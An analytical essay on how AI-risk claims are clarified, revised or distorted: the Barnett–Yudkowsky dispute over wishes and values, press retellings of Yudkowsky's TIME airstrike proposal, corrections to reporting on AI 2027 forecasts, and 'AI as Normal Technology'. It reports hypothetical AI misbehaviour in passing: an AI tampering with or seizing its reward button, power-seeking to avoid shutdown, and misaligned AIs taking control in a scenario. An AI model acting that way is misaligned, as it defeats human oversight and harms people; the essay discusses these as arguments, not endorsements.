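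Barnett and Yudkowsky argued again beneath the essay later in 2024. Barnett suggested that a reliable scoring function would make it easier to get an AI to care about human values, too. Those values may be complicated, but "do whatever this function scores highly" is short, so developers would have much less to instill in the AI. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can attach a function directly to an AI's preferences. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person who presses a button when things go well, and the AI may discover that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works just as well. Barnett was more hopeful, because judging work tends to be easier than producing it, and people can use tools with no goals of their own to help them judge. By this stage they mostly understood each other's points about the button, and their remaining disagreement was about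 engineering.

Other readers asked whether the complexity of values matters much to the argument. If training in effect drew an AI's values at random from all strings of N bits, the chance of drawing the right string would be 1 in 2 to the power N. For a hundred bits, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range, that is already about 1 in 10^30, so training would almost certainly miss even very simple values unless people could steer it. The argument would then rest mainly on the premise that nobody knows how to steer training, and complexity would add little. But complexity does matter if people have partial control. A developer who could reliably fix 200 bits, say, would succeed with 100-bit values and fail with 13,333-bit ones.

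### A warning that readers missed

Barnett's own post needed correcting almost as soon as it appeared. He put a warning at the top: "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." He asked that if readers remembered only one thing, it not be that. He also linked to another forum user's summary, which he largely agreed with.

The comments suggest that this didn't help much. The newsletter writer's draft summary had Barnett arguing that MIRI-style people who refused to change their minds were "being dense", but Barnett had written only that they should probably update. Another reader objected that the draft missed the difference between understanding values and having an explicit function for them. Someone else reasonably asked which part of the draft this objection was meant to answer, since the writer had discussed how well GPT-4 extracts preferences. A further commenter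 tried to clear up the confusion by contrasting the "actual" Barnett with a straw man, but had the actual one arguing that human values are relatively simple. Barnett has said, while discussing the summary he had endorsed, that this wasn't a large part of his post. Another reader admitted to overlooking Barnett's emphasis on GPT-4's willingness to answer on a first reading of the post.

In a February 2024 comment, Yudkowsky replied to someone who had written that models trained to follow instructions already grant wishes fairly safely, at least in text. He spent most of his reply on the difference between predicting what people want and having it as a goal. The commenter answered that they knew the difference and had claimed that the models do what people want, not merely that they can predict it. Barnett agreed with the commenter. As Barnett acknowledges, some people had put forward a distorted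 version of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", but he and the commenter had not, so the correction didn't answer most of their argument.

A year after the post, Barnett had not changed his mind about its content but blamed himself for being "too careless with my language". He restated his point more clearly, saying that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to pursue a slightly flawed goal with rigid literalness, whereas language models usually do what their users mean. He added that this was "not identical" to what he had argued in the post, which helps readers see that the new text is partly a revision. His original warning probably failed because he told people which position he rejected without giving them a memorable version of the one he held. "AI understands us" and "AI cares about us" are familiar ideas, and a reader who hears that he doesn't mean one is likely to settle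 on the other.

### Telling a clarification from a revision

To tell whether an author is clarifying an old claim or revising it, a reader can check whether texts from before the dispute state the clarified version or conflict with it. This dispute began when language models became good at following instructions, so anything written before about 2022 can serve as evidence. Yudkowsky said in 2024 that his 2007 self would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes" when asked whether a superintelligence could predict human responses, but that doesn't count by itself because he said it after the dispute began.

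Bensinger's September 2013 post *The genie knows, but doesn't care* begins with a person who imagines wishing for his values to be fulfilled and getting a catastrophe. He concludes that this couldn't happen, because a superintelligence couldn't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody had built it to hate him. Bensinger answers that the genie may simply not care what he meant. He writes that a superintelligence should understand the wish better than the wisher does, but that this makes human values part of its picture of the world without making them part of its goals. MIRI's 2017 agenda gives an example of the same idea: people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. The claim in Yudkowsky's note was in print a decade before he wrote the note, so the note passes the test as a clarification.

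Some defenders have made a stronger claim, suggesting that MIRI only ever thought caring was the hard part, and Barnett quotes Soares recalling that people used to argue that "the hard bit is in making it care". But in the 2013 post Bensinger also worries about what the programmers write down. They don't fully understand human values when they write the AI's first utility function, and their mistakes keep governing the AI long after it has become clever enough to see them. If one landmark on their road map is slightly off, he warns, "we lose the world". As Barnett points out, the genie doesn't care what its makers intended, but it does care about the goal they gave it. Anyone who now says that scoring was never part of MIRI's worry is revising the argument. Yudkowsky doesn't say this in his note, so the note can be an honest clarification and still not answer Barnett.

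In reply to Bensinger's post, a critic who had written about "dumb superintelligence" complained that he had never argued that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous. His point was that an AI that couldn't see the absurdity of making people happy against their will would be too incoherent to outwit anybody.

The test covers only what authors claimed, but readers may have learned something else from them in good faith. An approved animation of the essay came out on 27 September 2023, eight days before Barnett's post, and presented it as an introduction to outer alignment. That label makes the essay about the goal people give an AI, which is closer to Barnett's reading than to the note. When Barnett used the same label in 2024, Yudkowsky objected that somebody else had invented the distinction years after he wrote the essay. He was right about the date,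 and the squiggle maximizer has the same problem. Approving the film also doesn't commit Yudkowsky to every label attached to it. Still, anyone who learned the essay from the animation had a good excuse for thinking it was about specifying goals, and won't see the note unless they read the original.

### Changes that nobody announced, and one that somebody did

Barnett's charge concerns a few people at one institute. Tom Adamczewski had made a broader one in his 2019 essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He described the case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as depending on both misaligned AI and a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Later writers kept the worry about alignment but dropped the jump, or turned to different dangers such as misuse and war between great powers. They still concluded that AI deserved priority, but gave different reasons, and outsiders often couldn't tell which reasons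 had persuaded which people. Critics still make this complaint, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they had "no standard argument to respond to".

This is a reasonable complaint about a field, but it doesn't show that anyone in particular was evasive. If one person's argument in 2014 relies on a sudden jump and another person's argument in 2018 doesn't, neither has changed their argument, so neither needs to announce a change. The complaint is stronger against someone who dropped the older argument and kept defending its conclusion without acknowledging the change. To show that someone did this, a critic has to compare two dated statements by the same person, as Barnett tried to do with Soares.

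In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the alignment researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved that, in a broad class of simplified decision problems, most possible goals make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes not being switched off. People cited the theorems as mathematical support for instrumental convergence. Turner later asked readers not to rely on them as evidence about real AI systems, because they describe agents that are perfectly optimal for some reward, and he didn't think that training produces such agents. The proofs are still valid, but he no longer endorses using them to forecast how real systems will behave. Because he said so publicly, anyone who still cites the theorems that way can't claim to be reporting his view.

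## The TIME article on airstrikes against data centres

On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky made his argument to a general audience in a TIME article, which soon came up at a White House press briefing. Within two days he was correcting accounts of what he had proposed.

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought this was far too little, because he expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, which produce the most capable systems. Governments would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for training, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient,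 and would not exempt their own militaries.

Two sentences about enforcement caused most of the misreadings. In the first, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence reports said "a country outside the agreement" was building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the second, he wanted diplomats to make it explicit that preventing human extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and allied nuclear countries to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He didn't specify that the airstrike would be conventional, or which side might launch nuclear weapons.

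### Four retellings

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is a good example of drift because it quotes both sentences accurately and still misreports them. It says Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". He had not proposed this. He wrote of running a risk of nuclear exchange, and wanted to ban large training runs rather than all research. The article later says he urged the great powers not to "stop short of a full nuclear exchange", which makes nuclear war a step they should take if necessary. It also describes his cap on computing power as a cap on "power draw", meaning electricity. That mistake is harmless, but it suggests a hurried reading.

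The headline is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war, but the headline replaces his phrase "AI extinction scenarios" with "developing advanced AI". He thinks developing advanced AI leads to extinction, so he might accept the substitution. A reader who doesn't know that will think he would accept billions of deaths just to stop AI from improving.

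In another retelling, Yudkowsky calls for people to bomb data centres, with no mention of a treaty. The web address of a Futurism report contains the words "bomb datacenters". The report itself includes the airstrike sentence and makes clear that the strike would enforce a future ban. But its writer follows Yudkowsky's phrase "just shut it all down" with "by any means necessary", which Yudkowsky didn't write.

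The remaining version is that Yudkowsky called for violence. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate from April 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira recalls the investor Marc Andreessen making this charge soon after the article appeared. The word is accurate in the sense that an airstrike is violent, but a listener who hears only that Yudkowsky called for violence may well picture a man with a petrol bomb.

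| Version | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strikes | Nuclear weapons, with the countries enforcing the ban firing first | "By airstrike"; "run some risk" |
| Nuclear war is preferable to AI | A preference for war over any advanced AI | "Extinction"; "some risk" |
| Bomb data centres now | Immediate action against data centres in general | The international ban; "rogue"; the intelligence report |
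| Private violence | Attackers who act on their own | Governments, the ban and the diplomatic warning |

Even a short report could stay close to the TIME article. Business Insider led its story with "shut it all down", the article's refrain.

### What Yudkowsky clarified

On 30 March, Yudkowsky responded on Twitter to the accusation that he had called for violence. He argued that all law rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and may be shot if they try to escape. An effective treaty, he said, may likewise require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He had stated this openly so that honest critics could argue that the harm was too great. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He dislikes rules that stop people building housing, for instance, but doesn't endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them.

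The next day he explained that he meant the allies should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. Any nuclear exchange would then be "initiated by the other country". He had not suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign, and he added that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him.

This clarifies the article rather than revising it, because "by airstrike" and "run some risk" fit this reading much better than a plan to launch nuclear weapons. But Yudkowsky overstated how obvious his meaning was when he hoped it would be clear to anyone who hadn't "previously been lied-to" about the article. One forum critic who had the full passage read it as nuclear blackmail, then looked again and decided that Yudkowsky more likely meant conventional bombs. The mistake is understandable, because the sentence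 describes what "allied nuclear countries" are willing to do and mentions nuclear exchange twice.

When Yudkowsky quoted the sentence in his defence, he also replaced one clause with an ellipsis. That clause, which ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, is the best evidence for Vice's headline, and he didn't discuss it. His own example then went further than the article had. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believed that large training runs might wipe out humanity, and Russia began building a large GPU cluster. Yudkowsky wrote that the three countries would not let Russia proceed even if it were "a true and certain fact" that Russia would answer the cluster's destruction with nuclear weapons. Accepting certain retaliation is a stronger position than accepting "some risk". So he corrected the claim that he wanted to fire first, but confirmed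 much of what alarmed people about how much destruction he would accept.

Critics had also pointed out that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky conceded this and called a declared intent to strike a non-signatory "extraordinary". He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He added that he didn't expect any government to adopt his proposal.

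The concession weakens his defence of the day before, though it didn't change the proposal, since he had written "a country outside the agreement" from the start. He had defended the airstrike as lawful force, but a treaty that binds only its members doesn't obviously make it lawful to bomb a country that never joined. The Osirak raid does little to support his defence, because no treaty authorised it and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

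Some of his defenders have overlooked this point. In the 2026 debate, Shapira described the policy as enforcement against "a violator" of a "democratically voted on treaty". His opponent, the AI engineer John Alioto, replied that Yudkowsky had made no exception for countries that don't sign, even allies, so France could stay out and still face airstrikes. Alioto was right, so Shapira's description had also drifted from the proposal, though in a more flattering direction. Shapira partly conceded, saying that if only the United States and China signed and then bombed other countries' data centres, one could call that "internationally lawless". Alioto's own restatement drifted in the other direction, because he described a single country deciding on the strike "unilaterally", and Yudkowsky hadn't specified who would decide.

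### Whether the strike could start a nuclear war

Vice's writer also made an argument that doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky intended. If China or the United States bombed a data centre in the other, that "would start a war, full stop". The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and was unlikely to respond more mildly to an airstrike on San Antonio. Since both countries have nuclear weapons, a conventional strike could lead to nuclear war, even though nobody had proposed one.

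The example doesn't quite fit the proposal, because Yudkowsky wanted China to see that the United States wasn't seeking an advantage, and if both joined the ban, neither would be the country outside it. But the argument applies just as well to Russia, the example he chose himself. Readers who concluded that his policy could lead to nuclear war understood it correctly.

Forum critics doubted that the threat would work. They argued that a government that received such an ultimatum would suspect a bluff and expect more demands if it gave in. It would probably refuse, and might hide its data centres and speed up its research. The alliance would then have to back down or attack a nuclear power. The critics added that a world frightened enough to agree to such a ban would have milder options, such as cutting off the supply of chips.

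Yudkowsky replies that force is least likely to be needed when everyone knows in advance what will trigger it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he imagines that North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China warn that they are terrified and will destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, because that "wouldn't end well for them".

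That seems plausible for a weak state facing two superpowers, but it is close to the easiest case for his policy. The danger depends heavily on which countries stay outside the ban, and a warning that might deter North Korea could fail to deter Russia.

A recent attack offers a little evidence about escalation. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones took out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. This was retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. So an attack on a nuclear power's data centres need not bring a nuclear response. But the case is a poor guide to whether such a strike would start a war, because the two countries were already fighting one.

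### Restatements since 2023

The nuclear version was still appearing in October 2025, in the New Statesman's (2025) review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares. The reviewer accused the book of "sanding off his opinions" and remarked that there was "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time". This wrongly implies that Yudkowsky had previously proposed nuclear strikes. It also makes the book sound milder than it is, because the treaty it proposes would have governments bomb unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war.

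The accusation of violence returned in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Fortune (2026) reported that the man accused of the attack had a manifesto warning of human extinction by AI, and that some people online blamed "AI doomers". The manifesto doesn't show that he had read the TIME article in any version.

Most later restatements came from people already engaged in the argument. Shapira opened his debate by reading the original paragraph about airstrikes, so his listeners heard Yudkowsky's words before the softer paraphrase. He didn't read the sentence about nuclear exchange, which comes in the next paragraph. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote that nearly all the leading voices worried about extinction had for years condemned all violence except a state's enforcement of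 its laws.

Yudkowsky clarified his proposal in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he complained that opponents had fabricated quotations in which he called for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". The nuclear version is false even as a paraphrase. "Bombing datacenters" is harder to judge, because the words aren't his but destroying a building from the air is bombing it. When he objected, some people replied that he had "pretty much said that". They were right that he had proposed bombing, but wrong about the conditions, which distinguish an air force enforcing an international ban from what he called "some guy with a truck bomb".

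Yudkowsky also gave a practical reason why his view doesn't support private attacks. If somebody ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its unneeded chips, and Nvidia would keep selling everything it made. The danger can come from a data centre anywhere, so only a ban that applies everywhere could stop it. One commenter answered that an attacker might only hope to gain time. Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this, writing that shutting down 5% of AI research would delay the end only slightly, and that violence turns the public and politicians against the cause.

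One magazine review and a few pieces by participants can't show whether the drifted versions became more or less common after 2023.

### Where the correction appeared

Yudkowsky posted clarifications one and two days after the article, but on a different platform. Somebody later added them to the end of a copy of the article on a forum where many readers already knew his views. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page still lists the 2023 article first, next to an image whose file name includes "mushroom-cloud".

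Nobody seems to have measured who saw the clarifications. Most of Yudkowsky's Twitter followers had probably never believed the distorted versions. People who knew the proposal only from Vice's headline had little reason to look at his account. If they did, they found him telling them to put less trust in whoever had told them about nuclear strikes, which would be hard for someone who trusts Vice.

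Even an interested critic found the corrections hard work. Alioto complained that the airstrikes were in TIME for everyone to see, while the subtleties were in the footnotes of "a fifty-thousand-word post on X". He was surely exaggerating the length, but the complaint is fair. Yudkowsky has said TIME gave him one day to write the article. Adding "conventional" before "airstrike" might not have stopped Vice's headline, but every reader of the sentence would have seen the word.

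## The AI 2027 authors' correction of press reports

Retelling can distort forecasts as easily as policy proposals, but the distortion is easier to measure in a forecast because it contains dates and probabilities. In January 2026, several newspapers and magazines reported that a group of AI forecasters had pushed back the arrival of superintelligence from 2027 to 2034. The forecasters had moved their dates back, but by much less than seven years. They published a correction with a dated record of two members' views since 2018.

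### What the scenario forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about the next few years of AI. It is the best-known work of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and was published on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI systems come close to automating all coding early in 2027. They speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems, and within about a year one of them is superintelligent. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing, and misaligned AI systems take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and builds systems that seem to be aligned.

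The authors called the scenario both their "best guess" and "one of many possible futures". Eli Lifland, who did much of the work on dates, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, how both could be true. He said the team wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, then had to fill in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems develop in the story. Asked whether misaligned AI systems would kill all humans, he said that many of the authors had put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario, and that his own estimate was lower.

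When the team began drafting *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. The team uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By publication, his even-odds date had moved to 2028, but shifting the whole story to 2028 would have taken a lot of work. They kept 2027, which the team still considered one of the most likely years. The announcement on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

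### Why the most likely year can come before the median

The *mode* of a forecast is the most likely year. The *median* is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. Forecasts of AGI are rarely symmetrical around the mode, because AGI can't arrive in the past but could arrive decades later than expected. This makes the median later than the mode.

Here is an invented forecast made in April 2025:

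| When AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 14% | 44% |
| 2029 | 10% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| 2031–2040 | 24% | 86% |
| After 2040, or never | 14% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which has an 18% chance, the highest of any single year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there is a 70% chance that AGI will come later or not at all. If a reporter hears "2027" in April, then asks for the median in January and hears "2029", the reporter will announce a two-year delay, although the forecast hasn't changed.

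The AI Futures Project also publishes a third kind of figure. Its forecasting model has many uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI systems are improving. The group can run the model thousands of times with different inputs and take the median of the resulting dates, or run it once with every input set to its median. The two methods can give quite different dates, and the website for the group's newer model displayed the single-run date by default.

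Even subtracting one median from another can mislead. Lifland's median date for AGI was about three years after his median date for the automation of coding, but his median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years. The figures differ because his forecasts for both events have a long tail of late dates.

### What the newspapers reported

The group released that newer model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. The Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post all covered the change in the group's forecasts. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project sorted the mistakes into three kinds:

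| Error, according to the authors | Where they found it |
|---|---|
| Implying that they had been confident about 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing their old mode with a new figure of a different kind | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |
| Presenting results from Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Daily Mirror, Washington Post |

The new figure in the second row was usually the model's single-run date. The Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on Twitter.

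Inc's article appears only in the first row, which seems lenient. According to *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, AI systems are still automating coding around then. Humanity dies three years later, and only in one of the two endings. Inc therefore treated the story as a firm prediction and also got its date wrong.

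The Independent's article, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, was more careful and correctly describes 2027 as the authors' "most likely year". But it then gives 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence and, in the same sentence, reports a delay of "about" three years, although 2034 is seven years after 2027. It also quotes Kokotajlo as writing that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which should have ruled out measuring his change of mind from 2027. The Independent presents this quotation as his explanation of the December update, but he wrote it in November, before the group released the new model.

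The 2034 figure came from the model with Lifland's settings and was not Kokotajlo's forecast. It wasn't exactly Lifland's forecast either, because he adjusts the model's results using his judgment. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put his median for superintelligence at "probably 2036".

The two numbers spread quickly. On 7 January, TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, though Kokotajlo's own median for automated coding was late 2029 at the time. TechCentral.ie added that the change "sidelines" speculation about when AI might wipe out humanity, and The Independent noted that the new model gives no date for AI dominating mankind. The model was meant to forecast when AI will reach certain abilities, not when it might destroy or dominate humanity, so the missing date was not a retreat.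 Also on 7 January, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) said that a "Leading AI Doomsayer" was rethinking the timeline for humanity's end.

### How far the forecasts had moved

The correction includes a history of both men's medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft of the scenario) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
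| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The authors take a year given without a month to mean the middle of that year. By that measure, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between publication and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half. The modes moved less. Lifland told AXRP that the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them, a year or two later than in the scenario. A headline could fairly have reported any of these shifts as forecasters expecting AI to take longer, but none is close to seven years.

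Whether the authors had "retreated" also depends on the starting date. Lifland's forecast in January 2026 was three and a half years later than his forecast at publication, but three and a half years earlier than his forecast when the team began drafting. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018 and had moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. People whose forecasts move this much will often seem to retreat or advance, and one change of a few years is weak evidence about who is right.

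The correction separates a clarification from a revision. The clarification is that the authors were never confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. It passes the same test as Yudkowsky's note on wishes, because the evidence predates the dispute. Two months before publication, Kokotajlo wrote publicly that his median was "now in 2028", and in an interview about the scenario he said he would now guess 2028 instead of 2027. The revision is that the authors' medians had since moved later, a change they announced and dated.

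### How much the authors contributed

The title "AI 2027" did a lot to distort the message. Lifland told AXRP that the name was "definitely a contributing factor" in people's focus on the date, which was greater than the team had anticipated. If a very large audience will remember only a few words, a title made of "AI" and a year uses some of them on the claim the authors were least sure of. The qualifications in the text could not reach as many people as the title.

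The phrase "best guess" added to the confusion because a reader could reasonably take it to mean either the most likely year or the median, the date with even odds on both sides. The authors didn't explain which they meant at the top of the scenario until 22 November 2025, when they added a paragraph calling 2027 "our modal (most likely) year" and their medians "somewhat longer". That clarification is useful but oversimplified. Lifland described 2027 to AXRP as one of the most likely years or close to the modal year, and "somewhat longer" understates the gap to his own median, which was four years later at publication.

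The authors accept part of the blame for press reports that compared modes with medians. They call the comparison wrong "but tricky", because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently. A reporter would have found 2027 in the title and a date in the 2030s on the model's website, but would have had to search for the numbers needed for a proper comparison. People who followed the subject closely had trouble too. One reader on a forum where the authors post wrote that the scenario had always been faster than the authors' mode, and one of the authors replied that they had said median.

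The AI 2027 authors are less to blame for the other two errors. The model's website stated that the default results used Lifland's settings. The settings were his because he was the model's first author, but reporters attributed the numbers to Kokotajlo, who is much better known. As for confidence, the authors had stressed their uncertainty several times in the scenario, and the new paragraph had been near the top for more than a month when the January articles appeared.

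### What the authors changed

The correction mentions the new paragraph among the authors' efforts to be clear, but the paragraph's date shows that it wasn't a response to the January articles. The authors did respond to those articles by switching the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings and publishing a full table that gives the mode, median and single-run date separately for each milestone, where each applies.

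The table is the better remedy, because anyone who uses it can compare like with like. Changing the default doesn't make readers less likely to assume that the displayed numbers are Kokotajlo's, which was the most common mistake, but it does make that assumption correct. They may still think that he speaks for the whole group. In April, AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gave the correct new figures for both men but called Kokotajlo's the group's "median prediction".

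A commenter under the correction suggested that the group attach fixed verbal labels to its probabilities, as intelligence analysts sometimes do. The labels could help readers who think the authors were certain about 2027, but they wouldn't have stopped anyone from comparing a mode with a median, since both numbers were precise.

### What happened to the story afterwards

A copy of The Independent's article from 29 January 2026 carries no correction. The Independent is only one of the five outlets, and it could have amended the article later.

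The false comparison was still circulating in October. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported on a small AI news site that Kokotajlo had "revised his median AGI estimate in January 2026 from 2027 to 2034". His median had been 2027 until early 2025, so that number was out of date. He never had a median of 2034 for AGI. Voss had presented a date for superintelligence as one for AGI, an error that the authors' list doesn't include. One article on a minor site can't show how common the mistake still was, but it shows that the correction hadn't ended it.

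By then the authors had moved their forecasts earlier again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, judging by its quantitative predictions. At that speed, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

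In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI counts as an Automated Coder when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. These dates are for coding, so they can't be compared directly with the AGI medians in the table above.

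In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines still. They also began basing all the forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, some of the authors had ignored the chance that governments would slow AI down, while the group's published notes implied that they had allowed for it. Part of the difference between a forecast from January 2026 and a later one may therefore come from the change in assumption.

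The biggest move came on 10 November 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

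The update's authors all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that stage, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this stage before 2029 at only 50%. The authors put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

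The Marketing AI Institute reported that some sceptics claimed victory after Kokotajlo's median reached 2030, which looks premature given these numbers. Among them was the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued from the start that the scenario wouldn't happen by 2027 and complained that the United States was building national policy around a flawed timeline. Marcus could fairly point out that the authors had moved in his direction, but Kokotajlo hadn't conceded the point, since he still saw about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. It is also unclear how much policy depended on the date. Axios' *First look* (2026) recalled in July that Vice President JD Vance had read the scenario, but that doesn't mean he was planning around 2027, and it is unclear whether any official later cited the supposed retreat.

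The authors' November headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", could easily start the confusion again. It is a fair summary of their new view of AI research, but "after all" could lead readers to believe the story they spent January correcting, that they had once firmly predicted 2027 and then given up that prediction.

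## Clarifications of "AI as Normal Technology" and of METR's time-horizon graph

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*, came out twelve days after it, and its title also caused confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, argue that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and that people should stop treating it as a new species. They expect its effects to be profound but slow, because someone has to invent a method, a company has to turn it into a product, and then hospitals, law firms and governments have to change how they work. They call the last stage diffusion and think it can lag decades behind the technology where mistakes are dangerous. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. To deal with catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to respond quickly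 to harms that nobody foresaw.

In everyday English, "normal" suggests something unremarkable or harmless. "AI as Normal Technology" rules out that meaning in its second sentence: viewing AI as normal "is not to understate its impact". But many more people will hear the title than read the 15,000-word essay. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell admired the label as a bumper-sticker catchphrase and predicted that it "will lead to constructive misinterpretation". The essay also uses the label as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription, so two people can argue about whether AI is normal while one is talking about this year's chatbots and the other about the 2040s.

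### What the guide corrects

In September 2025 the authors published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which names several misreadings and objections and answers each.

| Misreading or objection | The authors' answer |
|---|---|
| "Normal" means mundane or predictable | Cars and social media had large effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and AI will too |
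| Technologies come in "normal" and "abnormal" kinds, and AI is one of the normal ones | They have no such classification, and mean only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies |
| A disappointing model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, supports the thesis | They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving fast, so neither a flop nor a breakthrough should change many minds |
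| The essay and *AI 2027* are two extremes, with the truth in between | The two rest on different accounts of how technology changes society, and comparing AI to electricity is hardly sceptical |
| A serious view of AI should describe the world of 2035 or 2045 | The future depends on choices people haven't made yet, and detailed scenarios make sense only within the rival view |
| The essay neglects AI that improves itself | The main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better design can't remove them |

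The answer to the first misreading is a clarification, because the second sentence of "AI as Normal Technology" already says the same thing. The authors admit they could have been more explicit about what "normal" doesn't mean. The answer about GPT-5 is unusual because it corrects people who were starting to agree with the essay. Interest had surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users, and the authors told them that they might not have understood the essay.

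They also replied to Scott Alexander, who had objected to their prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander argued that humans are unlikely to be close to the best possible forecasters, since evolution never selected them for forecasting. The authors answered that human ability depends on training and tools, including AI, as well as biology. This addresses his point but makes the prediction harder to test, because the original wording allowed the human team "simple automated tools", and it isn't clear that a leading AI model is one.

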